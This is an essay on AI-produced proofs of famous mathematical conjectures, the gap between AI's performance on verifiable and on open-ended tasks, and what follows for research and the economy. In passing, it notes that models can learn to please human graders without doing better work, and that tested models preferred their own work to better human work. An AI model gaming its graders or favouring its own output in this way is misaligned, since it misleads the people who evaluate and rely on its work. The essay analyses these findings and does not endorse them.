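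Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas behind the Riemann proof, but they have understood some shorter proofs in weeks, often with help from AI. One of the October results ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have caused strange behaviour in the prime numbers. Within about a month, mathematicians had posted several simpler proofs. Ben Green at Oxford found a particularly elegant one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, shortened it to three pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

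Human understanding seems to limit the pace of mathematics less than it could, because AI systems can build on one another's results before people understand them. OpenAI's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the same release, and four of the October papers cite the company's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. However, a mistake in an unchecked result could spread to everything that depends on it.

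### A faster pace or a backlog?

The AI proofs seem to have arrived years before human ones would have, but probably not centuries. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture with some more years of work. Alessandro Masullo had written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, over 900 pages long, without AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement and that they are still working through it. Torres notes that readers using AI reported problems in the draft within hours of its release, so the draft doesn't yet show that a human proof was close.

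On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of another central conjecture, open since the 1970s, about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This looks like a multiple discovery, though OpenAI may have had its proof for a while and published it in response.

Bringing hundreds of theorems forward at once, in nearly every area, greatly increases the number of problems solved each year, even though bringing one forward by five years need not change the pace of mathematics. The increase also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the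 end of 2026.

Some of the acceleration may be temporary. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had accumulated over many decades. Suppose there are 4,000 of these and people add 100 a year. A system that could solve them all would clear the backlog in one burst, then solve only 100 a year unless new problems came from another source. The October model failed on about nine problems in ten, so AI is not close to clearing the backlog. Later models will presumably solve more, so the burst could continue for some time.

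### Solving problems and choosing them

The four results show that AI can find new methods. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for well over a decade. She found the proof terribly written, but said it relied on a "completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike those experts had been using.

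But people had chosen the questions. Mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis because over 150 years of work had shown how much depended on it. Research taste includes the ability to see that a question will matter before anyone has done that work, and an AI given a list of famous open problems doesn't need that ability. Anthropic (2026) similarly argued in February that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to choosing which ones to solve.

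Sometimes the hardest part of research is choosing the question. After Astra proved that nonsofic groups, a type of infinite group, exist, two other models proved it too, in ordinary chat sessions. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often just that nobody has asked a capable model the right question. That suggests even existing models could prove more than they have if somebody knew what to ask. A company might get around this problem by letting models pose thousands of questions and seeing which answers turn out to be useful.

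OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* found that, of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, 68% had used it to develop research ideas. That doesn't show the ideas were good, and scientists who already use ChatGPT are more likely than others to value its suggestions. The value of research questions can also take decades to become clear, so 2026 is too early to judge how well AI chooses them.

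### Experiments, users and judgement

AI has made some biological analysis very fast. Researchers used thousands of AI agents to study existing data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents compared the effects of disrupting genes to findings in the scientific literature and suggested mechanisms that might explain those effects. Scientists still have to test the mechanisms, which will take much longer.

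Drugs that AI designs still have to be tested in patients. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published results from a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. AI helped choose the drug's target and its molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and larger trials take years.

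Evidence from materials research is weaker than it once seemed. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, with targets chosen with the help of computer predictions. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. A widely discussed 2024 study claimed that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials, but MIT said the following year that it had no confidence in the data. These cases are little guide to what the models of 2026 could do, but they show how easily people can overestimate progress when there is no equivalent of Lean to check it.

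Software is an intermediate case, because a computer can test whether code runs but not whether anybody wants it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper estimate, the number of releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half.

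Programmers may be spending some of the extra effort on better versions of existing products, which a count of releases would miss. Testing, design and decisions about what to build probably keep the rest from turning into releases. Downloads did not rise to match the releases either. This is less surprising, because publishing more software doesn't give people 30% more time to use it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.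 They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

This is a demanding test, and work that averages 82% could be very useful to a researcher willing to fix the rest. Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so the results may partly reflect how they like things done. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But the preference for their own work is a serious weakness, because a researcher who can't recognise better work will struggle to improve without outside help.

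### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can reliably check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

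The way developers train AI helps explain the gap. If a computer can check an answer, a model can attempt thousands of problems and learn from its successes, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from playing itself. Nobody has an automatic checker for research plans. Human graders are slow and expensive, they disagree, and a model can learn to please them without doing better work. On this view, proving the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually hard example of the kind of task that suits AI best, so the proof is weak evidence of how well AI can do other kinds of tasks.

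One reply is that the chasm matters less for takeoff than for most other work, because the results of much AI research can be checked. A researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error or makes a program run faster. Williams makes this point cautiously, saying that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. He also reports Yudkowsky's view that people had named this result in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic supports this reply.

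AI research still has an open-ended part, which includes deciding what to measure and which expensive experiments to run. Epoch's results suggest that models are weaker at this part, and the taste-based takeoff forecasts depend on those decisions. The gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks can also grow while AI improves at both. If models went from 20% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 80% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from zero to 15 points, but open-ended work would also change enormously.

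### From theorems to the economy

Few of the new theorems have an immediate use. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis as "none", because the algorithms it improves already have fast alternatives. OpenAI's October method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound and images, beats a limit that had stood since the 1960s, but it saves too few steps for an engineer to notice. The earlier matrix methods with exponents near 2.37 are also slower than simpler ones at any size that real computers handle, and a lower exponent doesn't by itself fix that.

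Mathematics has often taken a long time to become useful. Number theory had almost no practical use until the 1970s, when cryptographers used prime numbers to build the encryption that now protects online payments. If the theorems proved in 2026 take as long, they may not show up in productivity figures for decades. AI could shorten that delay by searching for applications, but companies would still have to build products and persuade people to use them.
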